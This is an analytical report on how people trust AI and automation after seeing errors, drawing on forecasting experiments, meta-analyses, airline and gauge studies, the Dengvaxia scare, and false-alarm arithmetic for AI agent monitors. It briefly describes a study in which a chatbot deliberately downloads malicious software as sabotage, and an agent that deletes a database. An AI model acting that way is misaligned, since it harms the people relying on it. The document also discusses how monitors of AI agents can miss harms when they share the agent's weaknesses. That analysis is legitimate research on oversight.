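Participants chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for ten applicants, earning $1 for each counted forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. Before choosing, one group practised on 15 other applicants and saw how far off their own forecasts were. A second group saw the model's forecasts for 15 applicants next to the right answers, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. The paper shows the results only in a chart, but *An example data analysis*, which reanalyses the public data, gives the counts.

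| What participants saw first | How many bet on the model |
|---|---|
| Neither | 59 of 91 (65%) |
| Their own forecasts and the answers | 57 of 90 (63%) |
| The model's forecasts and the answers | 23 of 90 (26%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) |

Seeing the model's forecasts cut its share of the bets from about two-thirds to about a quarter. Seeing their own mistakes barely changed people's choices, although those mistakes were larger on average than the model's. Across all five experiments, 741 people saw both sets of forecasts, and 83% of them saw the model do better. Even the people who saw it do better bet on it less often than people who had never seen it work. In one of the four experiments that allow this comparison, however, the difference could have been due to chance.

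Two online experiments found the same pattern with a different task. Participants ranked US states by their number of airline passengers, and they were less willing to rely on the model after seeing it err, even though it made about half as much error as they did. In another experiment, people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, and they were still less willing to choose the model after seeing it err, so attachment to one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation.

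However, the fall of about 40 percentage points in the admissions experiment is the largest among the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. The test statistics they report for the others imply falls of very roughly 12 to 25 points. The stakes were also low, with betting on oneself in the admissions experiment costing an average of 40 cents.

The participants' own estimates make the result look less like simple prejudice. People who had seen no forecasts guessed that the model would land within 5 percentiles 47% of the time, but the bonuses suggest the true figure was about 18%. People who had seen only the model's forecasts guessed 28%. In every group, participants guessed that their own forecasts would be that close at least 27% of the time on average, when the true figure was about 14%. Seeing the model's errors had made people's estimates of the model more accurate, but they still overrated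 themselves. The model and the human now looked about equally good, and most people who rated them equally chose the human.

A hospital could easily do the same with its prescription checker. If it counts the checker's errors for a month but never counts its pharmacists' errors, it may reject the checker based on accurate figures.

### Do people expect machines to be perfect?

One explanation for this harsh treatment of machines is that people believe machines hardly ever fail, so when one does, they notice the error, remember it and lose a lot of trust. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues proposed this in 2002, before the forecasting experiments, and called the belief a "perfect automation schema". In their experiments, students looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with help from a machine or another person. The students said they expected more of the machine, but they were more likely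 to ignore its help.

According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, later researchers split this idea into two parts and measured them separately: high expectations of automation, and the all-or-none belief that a machine either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. Only the all-or-none belief predicted how much trust people lost after an error. If that is right, a company that advertises its AI modestly may not protect itself much from losing trust, because a customer with low expectations can still treat one error as proof that the product is broken.

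Dietvorst and colleagues found that people expected too much of the model. In one of the airline experiments, participants with no experience of the task thought it would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly. They were just as unrealistic about people, expecting 17 exact answers when the real average was about 2. Even among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, seeing it err lowered the share who bet on it from 63% to 55%. Participants also thought that humans were better at learning from mistakes. That was a reasonable view of a fixed formula in 2015, but it is less clearly so for AI products that their makers update every few months.

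Experiments by Tobias Rieger and colleagues contradict the schema more directly. In *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (2022), participants made loan decisions with advice from a human, an AI or a simpler decision-support program. They trusted the human most, at about 85 on the trust scale, compared with 76 for the AI. After a bad recommendation, their decisions deviated about 50% further from the advice, and this increase did not differ between human and machine advisers.

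In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues gave participants a simulated medical X-ray task and told them that their help came from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. Participants trusted the expert most, the AI less and the novice least. They lost trust in all three after failures, and were no less forgiving of the AI than of the humans. Rieger's group concluded that people now hold an *imperfect* automation schema, in which they expect machines to make mistakes.

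Dzindolet and Dietvorst measured whom people relied on when they could choose, while Rieger's loan experiment measured how far people moved from advice they had already received. Rieger's results are still a reason for caution about treating the double standard as a fixed fact of psychology. Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021), in *To err is human, not algorithmic*, describe harsher reactions to erring algorithms as robust. But *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* reports experiments suggesting that people are harsher partly because the method is unfamiliar, and until recently the unfamiliar method was nearly always the algorithm. If so, in an office where AI has drafted the letters for three years, the penalty might shrink or even shift to colleagues who write them by hand.

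### Advice from algorithms that nobody has seen fail

Logg, Minson and Moore, in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), reached what looks like the opposite conclusion to Dietvorst's. People made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their estimate. Everyone got the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The study measured how far people moved towards the advice, from 0% if they ignored it to 100% if they adopted it.

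When 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, they moved 45% of the way towards advice from an algorithm and 30% of the way towards the same advice from people. Participants also moved further towards the algorithm's advice when predicting the chart positions of pop songs (37% against 21%) and how attractive one stranger would find another (38% against 26%). Logg's group asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average they predicted the reverse. Dietvorst's paper never claimed that people dislike algorithms in general, though many seem to have taken it as proof that they do.

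The two sets of findings are compatible because nobody in Logg's experiments had seen the algorithm make a mistake. When Logg's group repeated the airline task without feedback, 66% of participants bet on the algorithm's forecast over their own, almost the same share as in the control group of Dietvorst's admissions experiment. When the alternative was another participant's forecast, 88% chose the algorithm. People start out fairly willing to use an algorithm, but watching it fail turns many of them away.

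A new safety tool may begin with some goodwill, even from people who have had a bad experience with a different product, as long as they judge the two separately. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they will, since it found that people generalise more widely from AI errors than from human ones.

Experts may be less open to an algorithm's advice. Logg and colleagues also tested 70 national security professionals, many of whom made forecasts for a living. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and they were less accurate than ordinary participants who had received the algorithm's advice. Hospital pharmacists and security engineers, who would have to act on a safety tool's warnings, probably resemble these professionals more than they resemble people guessing weights for a small prize.

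### How large the aversion is on average

Three reviews published in 2025 pool hundreds of comparisons between AI and humans. They express the results as *d*, the average response to AI minus the average response to a human, in standard deviations. A negative *d* means people responded more favourably to the human. The right-hand column below converts *d* into the chance that a randomly chosen response to AI is more favourable than a randomly chosen response to a human, assuming that responses follow a bell curve. A chance of 50% would mean people had no preference.

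Qin and colleagues, in *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), reviewed 163 studies with 82,078 participants for *Psychological Bulletin*. They argue that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human at the task and don't feel the task needs personal treatment. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) covered 136 studies, and *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) covered 172. The results file *Descriptive Statistics* gives that last review's average for each period.

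| Comparison | *d* | Chance that the response to AI is more favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Qin: AI seen as more capable, personal treatment unnecessary | 0.27 | 58% |
| Qin: all other cases | −0.50 | 36% |
| Li: all studies | −0.15 | 46% |
| Zehnle: all studies | −0.21 | 44% |
| Zehnle: 2015–2019 | −0.42 | 38% |
| Zehnle: 2020 onwards | −0.12 | 47% |

On average, people mildly prefer humans, and this preference has weakened. But findings vary widely, and the results of Zehnle and colleagues imply that a new study could plausibly find anything from a strong preference for humans to a fairly strong preference for AI. As in Rieger's experiments, people preferred human experts to AI but had no preference between AI and non-experts.

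Most of the experiments pooled in these reviews compare how people respond to AI and to a person, without showing them a failure first. The reviews are therefore more informative about first impressions, and aren't evidence that people have become more forgiving. Li and colleagues did test whether people were more accepting of AI with reliable, low-error results, and found no significant effect. That is odd if errors matter as much as the forecasting experiments suggest, though reading that a system is reliable may affect people much less than watching it fail.

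How much the AI could do on its own had a clearer effect. Li's group found that people were less willing to accept AI that acts by itself than AI that gives advice, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. In the Zehnle data, aversion was −0.28 for highly autonomous AI and close to zero for AI with limited autonomy. A prescription checker that warns the pharmacist should therefore meet less resistance than one that blocks the prescription. But some automated safety tools have to block actions, because a warning that an AI agent is about to delete a database may reach its owner too late.

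Researchers have also tried to reduce the aversion, for instance by letting people adjust an algorithm's answer. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) pooled 32 such experiments and found a modest average benefit of 0.23.

### Obvious mistakes, and experiments with generative AI

Dietvorst's model produced one number per applicant, whereas a language model can write a fluent page containing an absurd sentence, which may be what people remember. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* (Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, 2026) tested this in four experiments, defining a blatant mistake as one that people with little expertise can confidently recognise.

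In two experiments, one with a model that estimated quantities and one with a large language model that solved reasoning problems, participants avoided algorithms that had made blatant mistakes. Mistakes that were just as wrong but harder to spot put them off less. Participants also avoided another person who had made a blatant mistake, much as they avoided the algorithm. When Müller-Trede's group repeated an influential earlier study, blatant mistakes seemed to contribute to the aversion there too. Some of what looks like prejudice against machines may be a sensible inference that people also make about each other, that a source that gets easy things badly wrong probably isn't reliable on hard things.

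The rule works less well for AI, which can fail at something trivial and then do something very difficult. It also means that the errors that drive users away needn't be the dangerous ones. Users may lose trust in an AI scribe that puts psychedelic mushrooms in a patient's record, but keep trusting one that writes 50 milligrams instead of 5 until somebody is hurt. After a wave of ridiculous failures, people could abandon fairly safe products and keep using ones whose errors nobody notices.

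In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured how much people would pay to use a generative tool after seeing it fail. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, one, three or five of which failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams with their own instructions, and earned 50 cents each time it succeeded.

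The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Someone who took the demonstration at face value and didn't mind risk would value the tool at 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. So the tool's apparent value fell by 20 cents, but the bids fell by only 6. People hardly abandoned the version that made five errors, though they undervalued the version that made one, perhaps because they doubted their own ability to instruct it.

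Whether the errors came on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference. This need not conflict with the experiments on blatant mistakes, because Müller-Trede and colleagues varied how easily people could spot the mistake, while Anthis and colleagues made failures on easy and hard diagrams about equally noticeable. The diagram experiment had no human alternative and no group that saw a perfect tool, so it can't show whether people punish AI more than they would punish a person. It does suggest that people respond to errors gradually when they can pay a little less for a flawed tool, instead of having to accept or reject it for all ten rounds.

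### Trust and use outside the laboratory

AI use in the United States has grown quickly, even though almost everyone who uses a chatbot has seen it get something wrong. This suggests that seeing errors does not make people abandon AI in large numbers. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and that 27% use AI every day.

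Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll from March, found that use of AI had risen while opinions of its effects had worsened. According to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, 51% of respondents used AI for research, up from 37%, but only 21% trusted its results. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55% in about a year. Silicon Canals points out that the share who trust AI's information most or almost all of the time had barely changed since April 2025, so The Decoder's title slightly overstates the loss of trust. Many of these users may be quite well calibrated, since it makes sense to use a source that is right most of the time without trusting it "almost all of the time".

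Well-known failures don't seem to have reduced use for long either. In May 2024 Google put AI-written summaries at the top of its search results in the United States, and within days people were sharing one that included advice to add glue to pizza. Google cut back the feature for some searches, and a year later it reported that the summaries had 1.5 billion monthly users. But the summaries appear whether or not users ask for them, so that number is weak evidence of trust.

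Lawyers have more choice about whether to use AI. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The case became widely known among lawyers, yet the share using AI in the American Bar Association's surveys rose from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024. The tools were also improving, so the share might have risen faster without the failure, and most of these lawyers had only read about it.

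*Most of you are rejecting AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries. More than half of the workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the previous 30 days, and another third hadn't used AI at all. National usage figures can still rise, because someone who tries ChatGPT at home but avoids the company's assistant at work counts as a user in the Rutgers survey. But a worker may bypass a tool without ever having seen it make a mistake, because it is slow or a better one is free.

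The laboratory results may not hold at larger scale partly because most of the experiments let people choose their adviser freely, which many people can't do in practice. Someone whose benefit claim goes through an algorithm, for example, usually can't ask for a human caseworker instead. Rutgers quotes one of its researchers, Katherine Ognyanova, as saying that people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us", and only the first of those reasons depends much on how well it works.

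Distrust of AI can lead people to demand control over it even when they don't use it less. Fewer than one in ten respondents to the Rutgers survey would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole. Between 45% and 54% wanted no AI at all in those decisions. These results suggest that the public would support human oversight as a safety measure.

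Low trust could reduce the use of automated safety tools more than it reduces the use of AI, although nobody seems to have tested this on real buyers. A company that distrusts its AI agent may still need the agent's work, but it can reject the program that monitors the agent and see no loss that quarter. The manager who decides has roughly the same choice as Dietvorst's participants, between software whose errors are on record and human judgement whose errors nobody has counted. If a regulator or an insurer required the monitoring program, the manager's opinion of it would matter much less to whether the company installed it.

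## Whether distrust spreads from a failed AI product to AI safety tools

Lee and See's distinction between trust in one function and trust in a whole system matters most when people use several automated tools. Researchers call trust component-specific if people judge each tool on its own record, and system-wide if one tool's failure makes people trust the others less. If system-wide trust is common, an accident with an AI scribe will reduce trust in a prescription checker, however well the checker works.

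### One unreliable aid among several

Most early experiments on trust in automation gave each person one automated system. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice had 36 people steer a simulated drone while watching two gauges, each with its own automated aid that warned of faults. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes Keller and Rice's 2010 experiment, in which an aid could be right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time. An unreliable aid reduced trust in a reliable one next to it.

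With two gauges, though, the bad aid made up half of the system. In another 2010 experiment, Rice and Geels used four gauges and removed the steering task so that participants could give the gauges their full attention. Distrust still spread. *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, by Winter, Rice and Reid, reports that it spread even when participants had accurate information about how reliable each aid was.

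Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) used eight gauges, each with its own aid, in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*. One aid was right 70% of the time and the other seven were always right. If all the gauges needed advice equally often, the whole system was right about 96% of the time. The faulty aid still affected how people treated the seven perfect ones, and it did more damage when it gave false alarms than when it missed faults. A safety tool that raises too many false alarms could therefore also reduce people's trust in the tools installed beside it.

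By contrast, when Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant in the early 1990s, occasional failures in one automated subsystem didn't reduce trust in the other two. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, note that only three studies on this subject lasted several days, including both of Lee and Moray's, and that these are among the few to find component-specific trust. People may learn to judge machines separately as they get used to them. Lopez and colleagues also suspect that time pressure and distracting second tasks make people more likely to judge all the components together, although Rice and Geels found that people did so without a second task.

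A hospital pharmacist may use the same software for years, which should help her tell programs apart, but on a busy shift she has little time to think about which program produced a warning. She is also new to any safety tool the hospital introduces, and the hospital may decide whether to keep it before she has used it much.

### Passengers who hear about a failure

People who buy safety tools, or vote on them, often know about a failure only secondhand, so the airline studies are more relevant to them than the gauges. Winter and colleagues asked 98 people from European countries to imagine a four-hour flight. In one version, the oxygen masks drop by mistake, and the pilot explains that the automation failed and there is no emergency. Participants then rated their trust in the masks and four other devices from −3 to +3. Those who read about the failure trusted the autopilot, the flaps, the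 landing gear and even the video screen at their seat less than those who read about an uneventful flight. In most cases, trust in these devices fell nearly as much as trust in the masks.

Rice and colleagues repeated the experiment with 94 Americans and found that distrust spread in the same way. They also asked 120 people to imagine a rental car whose low-fuel light comes on when the tank is almost full. This lowered their trust in the car's other devices, including the antilock brakes. A driver who distrusts the brakes because of a faulty warning light may use them badly in an emergency.

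The researchers looked for traits that predict whose distrust spreads most. Age, gender, education and knowledge of automation did not predict this. The only useful predictor was how negative people said they felt when automated devices fail, which is close to the result itself.

Distrust can spread to people as well as devices. In *System Wide Trust*, Mehta and Rice gave the oxygen-mask story to 392 people in the United States and India. The participants then had less trust in the airline's pilots, flight attendants, maintenance manager and chief executive. Emotion partly explained the effect.

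Some of this spread of distrust is sensible. The same airline maintains the masks and the landing gear, so a failed mask is weak evidence of careless maintenance, for which the maintenance manager and the chief executive are responsible. It's harder to see why a failed mask should lower trust in a flight attendant. Participants also rated a list of devices immediately after reading about one that failed, which may have encouraged them to connect the failure to the other devices. None of them had to decide whether to fly again.

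### Giving each tool its own identity

Lopez and colleagues tested whether a designer could limit the spread of distrust. They had 82 students use a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms of an imaginary house, either by hand or by asking a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had four, each with its own name and voice. After 12 rounds without a mistake, the automation for the living room began to fail 40% of the time.

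| Average trust (0–100) | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (now unreliable) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only for the living room. Lopez and colleagues conclude that separate voices encourage component-specific trust. But distrust didn't spread even with one voice, and trust in the three reliable rooms rose. Perhaps those rooms looked better next to an unreliable one, or the students were learning that they worked. The number of voices also made no significant difference to how often people used the automation in each room.

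Other attempts to distinguish machines from one another have worked less well. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment with four drones of different colours, shapes and sizes, in which one drone's mistakes still lowered trust in the others. In another, feedback on each component's performance helped participants tell the components apart, but the unreliable one still lowered trust in the rest. A distinctive name and logo would probably do little to protect a supplier's prescription checker from distrust caused by a failed AI product.

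### When a government algorithm fails

The gauges and oxygen masks were simple automation. In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Longoni, Cian and Kyung studied reactions to failures of AI in government, in 13 experiments with 3,724 people. They found that people generalise from one algorithm's failure to another algorithm more than from one person's failure to another person, an effect they call algorithmic transference.

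In the first experiment, 205 people read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32. An algorithm had made the decision, but half of the participants read that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations for the state of Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

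The half-point gap is modest, but it recurred in similar experiments. It was 4.81 against 4.30 in a sample matched to the US population, and 5.30 against 4.78 among people who worked or had trained in technology. In another experiment, participants took a 16-question test on AI and algorithms, and the gap was no smaller among those who scored well. A hospital's IT department may therefore be as likely as its nurses to distrust the checker after the scribe fails.

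Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see algorithms as similar to each other. When 502 participants rated how similar the algorithms or people doing such work were to each other, the average was 5.60 for algorithms and 4.46 for people. Perceived similarity statistically accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected mistakes. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers only measured beliefs about similarity.

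In the next experiment, the researchers tried to change this belief. Some participants read that states use different contractors, so their algorithms have very little in common. The gap between algorithm and person was 0.89 points (5.28 versus 4.39) among participants who did not read this and 0.19 points (4.64 versus 4.45) among those who did. The smaller gap could easily have been chance.

Human oversight also kept distrust from spreading more after an algorithm's failure than after a person's. After an algorithm had miscalculated disability benefits in Michigan, participants rated the chance of mistakes in Ohio at 5.39 if an algorithm made the final decision, but at 4.30 if an algorithm assisted a person who decided. The average was 4.60 among participants who read about a person failing in Michigan and another person deciding in Ohio.

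These results suggest that a supplier should explain how its safety tool differs from the product that failed, and that a hospital should let a pharmacist make the final decision, though the pharmacist may not catch the tool's mistakes. However, every participant read about some kind of failure, so the experiments can't show how much reading about one changed anyone's opinion. Participants might have thought benefit decisions were safer when people made them even if they hadn't read about the failed algorithm in Michigan.

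One experiment tested something fairly close to a safety measure. Its 200 participants read that either a language-processing algorithm or a person sorting complaints for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency that protects bank customers, had mishandled most of them. Participants expected more mistakes from an algorithm at their own state's consumer protection agency than from a person there (5.32 against 4.40). They were also less willing to submit a complaint to the algorithm (4.36 against 3.56, on a scale where 7 meant definitely not submitting one). If people acted on those answers, bad software at one agency would lead them to give up some of the protection that another agency offers.

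Distrust may also spread more easily as more people become uneasy about technology. In an experiment with 400 people, the gap between algorithm and person was statistically significant only among those who scored above about 3.2 out of 5 for discomfort with new technology. The average score was 3.4. Broad disillusionment with AI would presumably raise that average, although the experiment found only a correlation between discomfort and the gap.

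Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) found in *The AI Double Standard* that one AI's bad behaviour lowers people's opinions of other AIs. In a study of 720 people, participants read about a chatbot or human assistant at work who either deliberately downloaded malicious software, as an excuse for falling behind, or downloaded ordinary software and kept working. Those who read about the chatbot's sabotage rated the likelihood that chatbot assistants in general would act immorally at 3.93 out of 7, compared with 2.74 after the harmless download. A human assistant's sabotage also raised the rating for human assistants (3.49 against 2.67), and the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

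A second study, with 684 people, asked about much larger groups. Reading about one AI's sabotage raised participants' rating of how likely AIs in general were to behave immorally from 2.51 to 3.61. Reading about one human's sabotage barely changed the rating for humans in general, which was 4.15 instead of 4.05. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but it may simply reflect how much more people already know about humanity than about AI. Even after reading about the sabotage, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to behave immorally than humans.

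### Distrust of a monitor and the need for one

All of these experiments measured opinions or intentions, and none offered people an AI safety tool. This is a serious gap, because an AI failure gives people reason both to want such a tool and to doubt it.

Suppose a company thinks its AI agent makes one serious error a month, and that an automated monitor would catch 80% of those errors. It expects the monitor to prevent 0.8 errors a month. Then the agent deletes a customer's records. The company now expects four serious errors a month, but it also trusts AI less and thinks the monitor would catch only half of them. It still expects the monitor to prevent two errors a month, more than twice as many as before. The accident would make the monitor look less valuable only if the company now thought the monitor would catch less than 20% of errors.

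The experiments on gauges and airlines may exaggerate how much a failed AI agent would hurt demand for AI monitors. An agent's failure can give people a reason to want a monitor, but failed oxygen masks gave airline passengers no reason to value the landing gear more. The prescription checker is an intermediate case. If AI-written notes are adding the wrong drugs to patients' records, the hospital has more need for a program that looks for dangerous drug combinations, but the checker may also rely on those records.

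Researchers could test whether distrust spreads from an AI agent to a monitor by showing managers the agent's failure, telling only some of them that the same developer made both, and then letting them all spend real money on the monitor.

### How much spread is reasonable

Some spread of distrust is reasonable because one system's failure can be evidence about another. That evidence is stronger when the two systems have more in common.

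Suppose that AI systems are either good, with errors in 5% of uses, or bad, with errors in 30%. A buyer gives systems A and B each an even chance of being bad. Then A makes an error the first time she uses it. Bad systems make errors six times as often as good ones, so the odds that A is bad are now six to one, a probability of about 86%.

How much she should distrust B depends on the chance that A and B share a type, perhaps because they run on the same model. If that chance is 0.2, B is 86% likely to be bad in the 20% of cases where it shares A's type and 50% likely in the rest, which gives 0.2 × 86% + 0.8 × 50%, or about 57%. If the chance is 0.9, the same calculation gives 82%.

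| What the buyer knows | Chance that B is bad | Errors to expect from B in 100 uses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 17.5 |
| A made an error; 0.2 chance that A and B share a type | 57% | 19.3 |
| A made an error; 0.9 chance that A and B share a type | 82% | 25.5 |

A buyer who rejects B in the second case because "AI doesn't work" is overreacting, but in the third case she has good reason to be wary. She can also test B herself. Even in the third case, ten correct answers in a row should lower her estimate from 82% to about 18%, and twenty should lower it to about 1%. A safety tool's own record should therefore soon matter much more than another product's mistake. However, some safety tools look for rare events, and a monitor can run for months on harmless actions without giving its owner any evidence that it would detect a harmful one.

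A monitor that runs on the same model as the failed agent may deserve the distrust. If the agent deletes a database because it misunderstands an instruction, a monitor built from the same model may misunderstand it too and allow the deletion. If an agent takes 100 harmful actions a month, a monitor with different weaknesses might miss 10 of them, while one with the same weaknesses might miss 60. The buyer would be right to refuse the second monitor even if the supplier accurately reports that it catches 90% of harmful actions by other agents.

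Longoni and colleagues argue that people have little basis for treating government algorithms as alike, because agencies buy them from different contractors or build their own. Treating today's AI products as alike is easier to defend, because many run on models from a few developers, though buyers often can't find out which ones. If suppliers had to disclose the model behind each product, a hospital could see whether the scribe and the checker used the same one, and would be more likely to distrust the right tools. Even a shared model wouldn't show that both tools were unreliable, since a model that mishears speech may still be good at spotting dangerous doses.

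### Little credit for catching mistakes

A safety tool that loses trust because another product failed might regain it by catching errors where people can see it do so. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this could be slow. In the experiment, 157 people played students choosing courses with help from a human adviser.

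In half of the versions, the student chose an invalid course and the adviser did not notice at first. The adviser then either found the problem in a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check, or received a warning from an AI monitoring the conversation. Although every participant ended up with a valid timetable, advisers who had made the mistake lost trust, and participants were less willing to use them again. The AI that had caught the mistake gained no significant trust, whether or not the adviser had asked for its help.

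The AI in this experiment was always right, so the results can't show how an AI failure affects trust in a corrective tool. Each participant also saw only one conversation, and just 109 of them saw a version with AI, so Kim and colleagues could have missed a small gain. But if the finding holds more widely, a prescription checker could prevent many errors without gaining much trust from patients, yet still lose their trust after a scribe's well-publicised failure.

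Doctors might have their own reasons to dislike a tool that corrects them in front of patients, since patients would otherwise never hear about many of the mistakes. Kim's results are only partly reassuring. Once a mistake was visible, involving the AI did not significantly change how much trust the adviser lost, and the loss tended to be smallest when the AI monitored the conversation automatically. But Kim's study did not include a version in which the mistake stayed hidden, which an embarrassed doctor might prefer.

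### Dengvaxia and trust in other vaccines

A vaccine scare in the Philippines gives some idea of how distrust spreads from one safety measure to another outside the laboratory. *Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an ‘endless’ recovery* recounts that the country's health department began a school vaccination programme with Dengvaxia, a new dengue vaccine, in April 2016. In November 2017 the manufacturer, Sanofi, announced that the vaccine could make a later infection more severe in people who had not had dengue before vaccination.

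The government suspended the programme. By then, more than 830,000 children had received at least one dose, according to *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees*. The paper cites an estimate that 80% to 85% of the target group had already had dengue. The other 15% to 20%, roughly 125,000 to 166,000 of the vaccinated children, would be at added risk. Parents could not easily find out whether their child was one of them.

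Filipinos' confidence in vaccines in general collapsed. In a 2018 survey of 1,500 people, 21% strongly agreed that vaccines are safe and 22% that they are effective, both down from 82% in 2015, according to Taylor & Francis, the survey's publisher. Some of the others may still have agreed less strongly, so the survey doesn't show that 60% of Filipinos had turned against vaccines. But behaviour seems to have changed too, as *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance* reports that general vaccination rates fell sharply and that outbreaks of measles and polio followed.

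By the standard of the worked example, distrust spread from Dengvaxia to measles vaccines far more than the evidence justified. Measles vaccines had decades of good results, and Dengvaxia's problem was specific to dengue. If parents can lose confidence in vaccines with such a long record, a new AI safety tool with almost no record seems even more vulnerable.

There are other explanations for the fall in vaccination, however. *Behavioural and social drivers of routine childhood immunization* notes that coverage in the Philippines has long been well below the 95% target. *Misinformation, infighting, backlash* describes persistent problems with logistics and staffing in a country spread over thousands of islands. *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake* reports that confidence also plummeted in Indonesia between 2015 and 2018. Indonesia had no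 mass Dengvaxia programme, but it was having its own dispute about whether a measles vaccine was permissible for Muslims.

Politics probably mattered a great deal. President Duterte's administration had inherited the programme from the previous one. *A Crisis of Confidence* (2020) describes how some officials in the new administration, along with others, began raising public alarms about the vaccine, and how some people told the media that it had killed children. Heidi Larson, who led the survey, told VOA that the new government saw a chance to attack the old one. Fatima and Syed (2018), in *Dengvaxia controversy*, count 19 countries that had approved the vaccine. Most countries responded to Sanofi's announcement by updating their guidelines and labels, so the news evidently didn't have to cause a national panic.

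Much of the distrust seems to have been aimed at the authorities. Valido, Laksanawati and Utarini (2018), in *Acceptability of the dengue vaccination among parents in urban poor communities*, interviewed parents in Quezon City shortly before the suspension and held group discussions soon afterwards. The parents regretted the experience and trusted public institutions less. *Scared, powerless, insulted and embarrassed* also reports that parents' trust in the government declined. A parent who concludes that the health department is careless has a reason to avoid its measles vaccine, even if she knows a different company makes it.

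The damage may have lasted into the pandemic. *Proceedings of the second annual dengue endgame summit* summarises a talk by the physician Hoe Nam Leong, who said that the Dengvaxia scare reduced uptake of COVID-19 vaccines in the Philippines and several neighbouring countries. People had many other reasons to hesitate by then, so it is hard to say how much of the hesitancy was due to Dengvaxia.

If distrust of AI spreads through institutions in this way, a hospital may care less whether the scribe and the prescription checker share a model than whether the same people recommended both. A health ministry that had promoted the scribe and played down its mistakes would be a poor advocate for any other AI product. The hospital might do better to have an outside body test the checker, preferably one that had no part in choosing the scribe.

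## What happens when the warning or safety device is what fails

A safety tool can lose people's trust by being wrong too often. Suppose a company's monitor reviews 100,000 actions by AI agents, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Staff receive 90 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 8% of the alarms are real.

### Why most alarms about rare harms are false

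This monitor raises false alarms only a tenth as often as the prescription checker in the earlier example, which wrongly flagged 10% of safe prescriptions. But harmful actions are also ten times rarer than dangerous prescriptions were, so the share of alarms that are real is the same. The table shows how this share changes with the number of harmful actions when the monitor stays the same.

| Harmful actions in 100,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
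|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 100 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

When harm is rare, almost every action the monitor checks is harmless, so a further drop in harm reduces the number of true alarms but hardly changes the number of false ones. For half the alarms to be real when 100 actions are harmful, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 0.09% of harmless actions, a rate eleven times lower. The company could reach that rate by making the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor would then miss more harmful actions. To avoid this trade-off, the company would need a monitor that is better at distinguishing harmful actions from harmless ones.

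Improving the agents therefore makes the monitor look worse. If their developer cuts harmful actions from 100 to 10, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, and the staff have even less reason to take the next alarm seriously.

Even so, a monitor whose alarms are 92% false can save a lot of time. At one minute each, checking its 1,089 alarms takes about 18 hours, whereas checking all 100,000 actions would take nearly 1,700. The staff would still see 90 of the 100 harmful actions if they kept reading carefully after several hundred false alarms.

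### False alarms and misses in the laboratory

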